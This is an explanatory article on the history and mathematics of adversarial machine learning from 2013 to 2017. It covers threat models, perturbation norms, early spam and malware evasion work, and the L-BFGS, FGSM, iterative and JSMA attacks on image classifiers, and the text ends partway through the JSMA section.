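# Adversarial machine learning, 2013 to 2017: how attacks on image, face and speech recognition made a research field

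## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), uses a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels correctly. An attacker then adds a pattern of pixel changes, called a perturbation, that is too faint for a person to notice, and the network labels the photograph an airliner. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. The field began with work on spam filters and similar security software, and grew quickly after researchers reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2013.

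The years 2013 to 2017 make a natural period because deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had only just become the standard tool for vision and speech. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that deep networks beat the older statistical models on a range of speech benchmarks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) dated the turning point in vision to 2012.

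### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each possible class. For a greyscale picture, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers and one of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528.

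For a sound, the numbers are samples of the waveform, thousands of them per second. The speech recognisers that Hinton and colleagues described begin by converting the waveform into short frames of coefficients. Engineers designed this step to discard information that does not help to tell words apart. The network then gives probabilities for small units of speech in each frame, rather than one label for the whole recording. An attacker who edits a sound file has to make a change that survives the conversion and still affects these probabilities.

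The network's last layer outputs raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a network has three classes and gives a picture the logits 2.0 for pig, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for airliner. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, here pig.

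The loss is a single number that measures how bad that answer is, given the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, which for a picture with one correct label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. If the picture shows a pig, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the network had given pig a probability of only 0.10, the loss would be about 2.30.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The training program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight increases slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled examples.

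An attack uses the same mathematics as training but changes the input instead of the weights. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives one slope for each pixel, and then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Let θ be the weights, x the input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Training adjusts θ to make loss(θ, x, y) small on average over the training data. An untargeted attack holds θ fixed and chooses δ, within some set of allowed changes, to make loss(θ, x + δ, y) large. The direction of the change matters a great deal, because random noise of the same size changes some pixels in ways that increase the loss and others in ways that decrease it, so the effects largely cancel and the network's answer usually stays the same.

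### How large is the change?

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since the attacker could simply swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner. Even a loose limit can be too loose. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do anything with that. So researchers cap the size of the perturbation, and for that they need a measure of size, a norm. Three are in common use:

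- L0 is the number of values that changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

If an attacker changes four grey pixels from 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.23, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.90, the perturbation is (+0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). Its L0 size is 2 because two values changed. Its L2 size is the square root of 0.0009 + 0.0016, which is 0.05. Its L-infinity size is 0.04, the largest change to any pixel.

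Now let the attacker move all four pixels by 0.03 instead. L0 rises to 4 and L2 to 0.06, but L-infinity falls to 0.03. Which perturbation is smaller depends entirely on the norm. (For colour images there is a further wrinkle with L0: Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs.)

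None of these norms measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that no metric of this kind does so perfectly. The norms are still useful because they are exact and anyone can check them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that a model that fails against small-norm perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. But a model that withstands every small perturbation in L-infinity could still misread a slightly rotated picture.

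Writers also disagree about whether the change must be small. Carlini and Wagner require the altered input to be close to an original, so they exclude hidden voice commands, which are recordings that a speech recogniser accepts as speech but people do not hear as speech. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires only that a modified input make a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The broader definition suits the history better because some of the best-known attacks of the period used changes that anyone could see or hear.

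### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, for the good reason that no experiment can prove a defence's designers wrong if they never state what it should withstand. An attack must also stay within the threat model to break the defence. If the designers claim that a defence withstands L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a small L-infinity perturbation but exceeds 1.5 in L2 has not broken it, though the attack may still be useful to learn from.

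**Goal.** An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, and a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer. For the pig, "anything but pig" is untargeted and "airliner" is targeted. The two goals differ widely when a model has many similar classes, since mistaking one breed of dog for another already counts as an untargeted success. In some settings, only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer wants a detector to pass the program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) notes that earlier security research used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, whatever the wrong answer was.

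**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or trains a substitute model, attacks that, and tries the results on the real one. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker targeting an image recogniser knows at least that its inputs are pixels, and can guess roughly what sort of pictures its makers trained it on.

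Companies rarely release their models' weights, but researchers still test against white-box attacks, for the same reason that cryptographers publish their algorithms. Secret designs tend to leak, and Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that truly resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, but a model that resists a less informed attacker may still fail against a fully informed one.

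An attacker's **capability** is which values they may change, by how much, and by what route. Most papers on image recognition assume that the attacker can set the network's input pixels directly. A physically realisable attack is harder because a camera or microphone must first capture the altered object or sound. Other domains have constraints that can't be expressed as a norm. For example, an attacker may change a malicious program a great deal as long as it still runs and does its damage.

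An attacker's capability also includes when they can act. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model is faulty. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the inputs to a model that has already been trained. "Evasion" is the security field's older name for what deep-learning researchers came to call adversarial examples, and everything that follows concerns evasion.

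### Datasets, budgets and robust accuracy

Nearly all the image experiments use one of three public collections.

- MNIST consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, among them cats, trucks and airplanes.
- ImageNet, in this literature, usually means the subset from a yearly recognition contest, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

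Programs were quickly getting better at recognizing ordinary pictures while the attacks accumulated. The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is missing from a program's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person.

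The limit on a perturbation's size is called its budget, written ε. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. The four-pixel perturbation above would exceed this limit, because its largest change is 0.04 and 8/255 is about 0.031. The version that moved all four pixels by 0.03 would stay within it. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and a much larger 0.3 for MNIST. The usual budget for ImageNet is now 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists this as a standard setting, along with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. That L2 budget is stricter than the L-infinity one, because moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74.

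An attacker can use such a measure in two ways, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares. The attacker can fix a budget and look for any perturbation within it that works, which gives the model's robust accuracy. Or the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that works, whatever its size, which gives an average or median distance as the model's score.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack, and it can be much higher. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the example of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget. Ordinary testing is poor at exposing this kind of weakness because it doesn't search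 for failures as an attacker does. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count the inputs for which no successful perturbation exists anywhere within the budget. Nobody can search all of that space for a large network, so in practice researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count what survives. The number therefore depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on adversarial examples as a defence, under several attacks with the same budget of 8/255:

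| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one gradient step | 56.1% |
| White-box, seven smaller steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, twenty smaller steps | 45.8% |
| Black-box, seven steps computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Black-box, seven steps computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Someone who tried only the last attack in the table would have concluded that the network was almost immune. Even 45.8% is an upper bound on the true figure, because another attack might succeed on a picture where one has failed.

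## Who discovered adversarial examples, and when?

Two groups of researchers discovered adversarial examples separately. Computer-security researchers had studied disguised spam since 2004 and had moved on to malware by 2013. In December 2013, deep-learning researchers studying what neural networks learn reported the same kind of weakness in image classifiers. The deep-learning report drew far more attention, and some of the security researchers have disputed the usual history since at least 2017.

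### Spam filters, 2004 to 2006

In the early 2000s the standard spam filter was naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, then adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to lower the total by padding their messages with ordinary words.

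Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer loses points for each change to a message, gains points if the message is delivered, and looks for the changes that get it through for the fewest points lost. In their simplest test, the spammer could only add words, losing 1 point for each, and gained 20 for a delivered message. The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A second filter, designed to predict the spammer's changes and adjust for them, missed 93.

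That second filter had information that no real filter has, because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs. They also let the two sides take turns for many rounds, and the game never stabilized. The spammer added words that looked innocent, which made those words suspicious in the next round. The spammer then dropped them, and they looked innocent again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers don't normally know the filter's weights. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that gets through and treats it as a heavily changed version of the desired spam message. The attacker then undoes changes, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up weighted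 yes-or-no features, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

They tried it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, letting the attacker choose from a dictionary of 23,000 words. The median attack changed 23 words to pass a naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass another common type of linear filter. It also needed about 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for the other filter, enough that a mail provider might well notice. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the test messages to about 25,000 and 10,000, while adding only a few more changed words. These medians leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for the other filter.

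Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, widened the question from spam to any system that learns. Their running example was a program that monitors network traffic for break-ins, and they sorted attacks on it along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack is what researchers now call poisoning. An exploratory attack probes or analyses the finished system.
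- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular intrusion or a small set of them, and an indiscriminate attack settles for any that works.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that people can't use the system.

Disguised spam is an exploratory integrity attack in this scheme. Barreno and colleagues also proposed defences, such as adding randomness to the boundary between normal and harmful inputs, but called this part speculative. The axes lasted better than the defences, and Biggio and Roli built their own threat model on them, adding privacy as another kind of violation and a separate entry for which wrong answer the attacker wants.

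A small research community formed around these papers and held a workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2007. The annual Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), which reached its tenth edition in 2017, already included a paper called "Adversarial machine learning" in 2011.

### A gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers

By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade. A linear classifier gives every feature one fixed weight, so an attacker who knows the weights can immediately see which features to change. Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool.

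In February 2013, Šrndić and Laskov's *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* seemed to confirm this. Their detector used a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The nonlinear version, which uses an RBF kernel, scores each new file by how close it lies to malicious and harmless training examples. Šrndić and Laskov took the file that the detector considered most clearly harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files that the nonlinear SVM missed rose from 28 to 30. (The two additional files are 0.04% of the total, although the paper prints 0.025%.) The same attack cut a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered and was hard to invert.

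The weak point was the attack, which only copied a harmless file. A systematic search might still find a disguise that worked. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented such a search in September 2013, in the conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They posted it to a preprint server only in 2017. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors, so they helped to refute their own hypothesis within the year.

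The attack does not need to invert the transformation. It needs only the gradient of the classifier's score. Let g(x) be the score of a file x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures distance and d_max is the budget. The attack computes the gradient of g at the current file and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step goes over the budget, the attack moves the file back to the edge of it. It repeats this until the score stops improving. For the RBF classifier, g is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each stored example xᵢ, where γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The derivative of each term is −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ), which anyone with the trained model can compute. The gradient is the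 weighted sum of these derivatives, so each stored example either pulls the file towards itself or pushes it away.

Gradient descent can also get stuck, because far from any training data the score may be nearly flat or have a low point that is still on the malicious side. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional second term, which they called the mimicry component, that favors files close to known legitimate ones. A parameter λ sets its strength.

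Their first demonstration used MNIST digits. The classifier had to tell 3s from 7s, and the attacker could change the picture's grey levels by a total of 5,000, an average of about 6 out of 255 for each of the 784 pixels. Without mimicry, the classifier mistook the altered 3 for a 7, though to a person it only weakly resembled one. With mimicry, the picture became a visible blend of the two digits. Biggio and Roli later described these pictures as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but according to the 2013 paper, the target was a linear SVM trained on 100 digits. The paper's evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from its other experiment, on PDF files.

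For that experiment the researchers collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs and described each file by how often it contained each of about 100 keywords. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. The researchers set every classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files and then compared how many malicious files got through.

Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past the linear SVM. The RBF version took somewhat more keywords to evade but failed in much the same way. Neural networks with a single hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, because their score was so flat in places that the attack had no slope to follow. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and it then evaded the networks too.

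In the last test, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as in the original training set, used the real classifier to label them, and trained a surrogate classifier on those labels. Attacks computed on the surrogate worked on the real classifier almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge. This is an early demonstration of transferability, though an easy case, because the surrogate was the same type of classifier and its files came from the same source as the original training data.

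The experiment refuted the idea that nonlinearity protects a classifier, but it used another research group's keyword features and so did not attack Šrndić and Laskov's own detector. A year later, Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) considered an attacker with only partial knowledge of a detector deployed online. Biggio and Roli report that this paper used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

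### Deep networks, December 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted the preprint *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013. They worked at Google, Facebook and two universities, and their subject was how deep networks represent what they have learned, not security.

Szegedy and colleagues first studied the individual units in a network's layers. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the pictures that activated it most strongly and looking for what these had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units, and the resulting sets of pictures looked just as meaningful. They concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole rather than in individual units.

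The second question concerned stability. A network that recognises ordinary photographs well ought to give the same answer when a photograph changes imperceptibly. The researchers tested this by looking for the smallest change that would alter the answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli the researchers had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change.

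In symbols, given a picture x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 size such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is awkward to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty. In the version that Carlini and Wagner give, the attack minimises:

c · ‖r‖² + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises distance from the original picture. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged. As c falls, the best solution can include larger changes, until at some point the network gives the label l. The attack tries different values of c and keeps the picture closest to the original that the network labels l. For each value it runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation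 method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. The result is only approximate, because the loss of a neural network has many local minima and the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

The attack worked on every network Szegedy and colleagues tried. One was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They made changes too faint to notice to a series of quite different photographs, including one of a school bus, and AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. They called such pictures "adversarial examples", the name still used today.

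They then tried the altered pictures on other networks. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half of the 60,000 MNIST training digits and a third network on the other half. Examples made for the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Those perturbations averaged about 0.06 per pixel. When the researchers enlarged them to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. So the perturbations were not specific to one network, although the smallest ones carried over rather poorly.

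The paper also made a first attempt to explain adversarial examples, suggesting that they occupy regions so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, which would account for the networks' good test scores. Later researchers proposed other explanations. As a first remedy, the paper proposed adding adversarial examples to the training data. This showed some promise, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that running L-BFGS inside the training loop took too much computation to be practical. That paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs much less computation.

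### The smallest change or the most confident error

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, while Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the size of the change and made the classifier as wrong as they could within it. This difference matters to anyone who has to defend a real system.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues argued that a sensible attacker will go further than just crossing a classifier's boundary, because a small adjustment to the classifier easily stops an attack that only just crosses it. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0, and each ordinary word added to a spam message lowers its score by 1 point. A message that scores 3.5 needs at least four added words to get through, which lower its score to −0.5. Adding ten words lowers it to −6.5. If the filter's owner then moves the threshold to −1, the filter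 catches the first version but still lets the second through.

Biggio and Roli therefore say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They think this idea comes from the 2013 deep-learning paper, whose purpose was to measure how sensitive networks are. In their view, a security test should limit the size of the perturbation, assume the attacker uses the full amount, and plot how accuracy falls as the limit rises. They add that examples misclassified with high confidence transfer better to other models. The MNIST results are consistent with this, since enlarging the perturbations raised the success rate on the third network from 5.9% to 43%. Carlini and Wagner also used high-confidence examples to break defences that had stopped minimally perturbed ones.

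Two points count against Biggio and Roli's objection. First, security researchers had also looked for minimal changes. Dalvi and colleagues solved for the disguise that took the least effort, and Lowd and Meek compared the number of words their attack changed with the fewest possible. Second, for an attacker with full knowledge, the two approaches can yield the same information. If a researcher knows the smallest successful perturbation for every test picture, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of pictures whose smallest perturbation exceeds that budget (leaving aside pictures the model gets wrong anyway). The objection is strongest where a paper reports only an average distance, or where the attacker has to work from a surrogate and needs some margin for error.

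### 2004 or 2013?

If an adversarial example is any input deliberately altered to fool a trained model, the field dates back to at least 2004. By 2006 researchers had framed the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, published a black-box attack with a proof, built a classifier that anticipated attacks, and drawn up a taxonomy. By September 2013 they also had a gradient attack that kept changes to the input within a budget, and a working surrogate model. Biggio and Roli argue that deep-learning researchers then unknowingly reinvented much of this, including surrogate models and iterative gradient attacks that bring the input back within the budget when a step exceeds it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, co-written by Ian Goodfellow, who had also co-written the December 2013 paper, pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks.

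The work Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004 may not have been the first. According to Wikipedia's article on adversarial machine learning, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed some months earlier, in January, that one learning spam filter could find the words needed to defeat another. Biggio and Roli mention still earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material.

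The case for December 2013 depends on how surprising the result was. Szegedy and colleagues made some of the best image classifiers of the time fail with changes that people couldn't see, on a task where no one was trying to cheat. Nothing in the earlier work had predicted that. It was no surprise that spammers could fool a word-counting filter by adding ordinary words, because this changed the evidence the filter used, and a reader could see the padding. The change to Biggio and colleagues' digit was also visible, and their neural networks had one hidden layer. Szegedy and colleagues' transfer result was also stronger, because it held between networks with different architectures and even between networks trained on separate sets of data. Their work turned a security problem into a question about what networks learn, which brought in many researchers who had never thought about spam.

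Both claims to priority are sound, because they concern different discoveries. Evasion as a research problem dates from 2004. Biggio and colleagues were first, by about three months, with the gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that imperceptible changes defeat deep networks. Biggio and Roli themselves describe a parallel discovery that started from different premises. Their timeline makes the gap look wider than it was, because it uses peer-reviewed publication dates and so places the December 2013 preprint in 2014.

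Later writers differ in how much credit they give Szegedy and colleagues. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* introduces their paper as the first on what came to be called adversarial examples. The survey *Adversarial Examples: A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (2018) credits them with both discovering and naming the phenomenon. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning* (2017), more carefully credits them with the first adversarial examples against deep neural networks.

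Security papers tend to start the history earlier. *Adversarial classification* (2018), on fraud and spam, calls the approach of Dalvi and colleagues pioneering. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) states that Biggio's 2013 attack anticipated the discovery in deep networks. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) states that the attack was the first to show nonlinear malware detectors failing. Biggio co-wrote both malware papers, so they restate the claim more than they independently support it. In an October 2025 keynote, Biggio (2025) still showed a timeline that set the deep-learning papers beside older security work.

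Both sides have won awards. In 2022 the machine-learning conference ICML gave its Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Laskov, though Analytics India Magazine reported that the paper was about poisoning SVMs rather than evading them. Biggio and Roli's history of the field won a best-paper award and a 2021 medal from the journal *Pattern Recognition*, according to Biggio's lecture slides. In 2024 the deep-learning conference ICLR named the paper by Szegedy and colleagues runner-up for its first Test of Time award. By then the two groups were working together. In 2022 Biggio and Laskov had joined Konrad Rieck and Nicholas Carlini in organising a seminar on machine-learning security at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany.

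## How did the image attacks of 2014 to 2016 find their perturbations?

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 worked but was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) timed it at more than 50 seconds per picture on one CIFAR-10 network. Between December 2014 and July 2016, researchers published four faster attacks. All four use gradients with respect to the input, and they differ mainly in which norm they keep small and how many gradients they need. In the same period, another group made images without starting from an original picture, and networks confidently classified these images even though people couldn't recognise them.

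### Many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Their argument starts with a linear model, whose score is the weighted sum w·x. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the score rises most when the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε:

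η = ε · sign(w)

Each input then raises the score by ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn in total.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.1 and the attacker changes every input by the usual budget of 8/255, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or about 9.6. If the attacker picks each direction at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only √3,072 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or about 0.17 (taking every weight to be exactly 0.1 in size). The two perturbations are equally large in L-infinity and in L2, but if the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, the random one multiplies those odds by about 1.2 and the deliberate one by about 15,000.

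The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs. It is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, but only 1.7 in three dimensions, which may be why the effect seems strange. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar point about intuitions formed in a three-dimensional world.

They tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%. The argument is less exact for deep networks, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

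### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss gives the next best thing, a slope for each pixel at the current picture. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats these slopes as if they were the weights of a linear model:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Ignoring the sizes of the slopes makes sense under an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a gentle slope can move the full distance. To aim for a chosen label t, the attacker computes the loss for t instead and subtracts the step. The attack takes one gradient computation.

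With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error of a network built from maxout units (another nearly linear type) to 89.4%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read MNIST digits after such a large change because the digits are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, the error was 87.15% with ε = 0.1, but Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the pictures first, so this ε isn't comparable with the modern budget of 8/255. They also changed the label a network gave to an ImageNet photograph with an ε of 0.007, about one step on the 256-step scale of an image file.

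Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are close to linear. When they moved an image of one digit along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner found a similar pattern with a different attack: the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

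*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a stricter version of the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides the space of possible pictures into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so the strict version implies that a picture and its FGSM version share a region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than random directions did. This refutes the strict version but doesn't contradict the other measurements, because a logit can still rise fairly steadily while the picture passes through many regions.

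Some theory also supports FGSM. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proved the claim in its title, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to networks with more layers. Both results are for networks with random weights and may not hold for trained ones. No explanation of why adversarial examples exist is widely accepted, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which proposes that they arise because networks store more features than they have neurons, causing the features to interfere. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, builds on that idea but still calls the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research.

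### Taking several smaller steps

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original picture. Once the picture has moved, some of the slopes change sign, and the rest of the step may push those pixels the wrong way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method starts with x₀ = x and repeats:

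xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y)))

Clip moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. The step size α was 1 on that scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. The attack broadly resembles the 2013 attack of Biggio and colleagues, and adding a random starting point to it produced the projected gradient descent attack of 2017.

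An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of dog for another, so Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version. It finds the label that the network rates least likely for the picture, then changes the picture in steps that lower the loss for that label, so the network might label a picture of a dog as an airplane.

They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using a network called Inception v3. Even at ε = 2, FGSM halved the share of pictures the network labelled correctly. Raising ε to 32 caused few further errors; *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the error between these values as roughly 63 to 69%. At higher values, the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. The iterative methods made finer changes and fooled the network more often at small ε. In random samples of 102 pictures,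 with ε = 8, the correct label stayed among the network's top five guesses for 57.8% of pictures after FGSM, 31.4% after the basic iterative method and 6.9% after the least-likely-class version.

The iterative method's extra steps matter most when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner later ran FGSM and the iterative method on Inception v3, letting each use whatever ε it needed. When any wrong answer counted as a success, both methods always succeeded, with a typical change of 0.004 per pixel. When the target was a random label, FGSM succeeded on 2% of pictures and the iterative method on 99%.

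### Changing only a few pixels

FGSM changes every pixel slightly, which suits photographs but is of little use for disguising a program, because most edits might break it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed an attack that instead keeps the number of changed features (L0) small, and suggested that it would make malware easier to disguise.

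The attack needs the Jacobian, a table with a slope for each pair of pixel and class. The slope is the rate at which the class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter. For a target class t, let α be a pixel's slope for t and β the sum of its slopes for all the other classes. Brightening the pixel helps if α is positive and β is negative. The attack gives each such pixel the value α · |β| and every other pixel 0. These values form a saliency map, and the attack is usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

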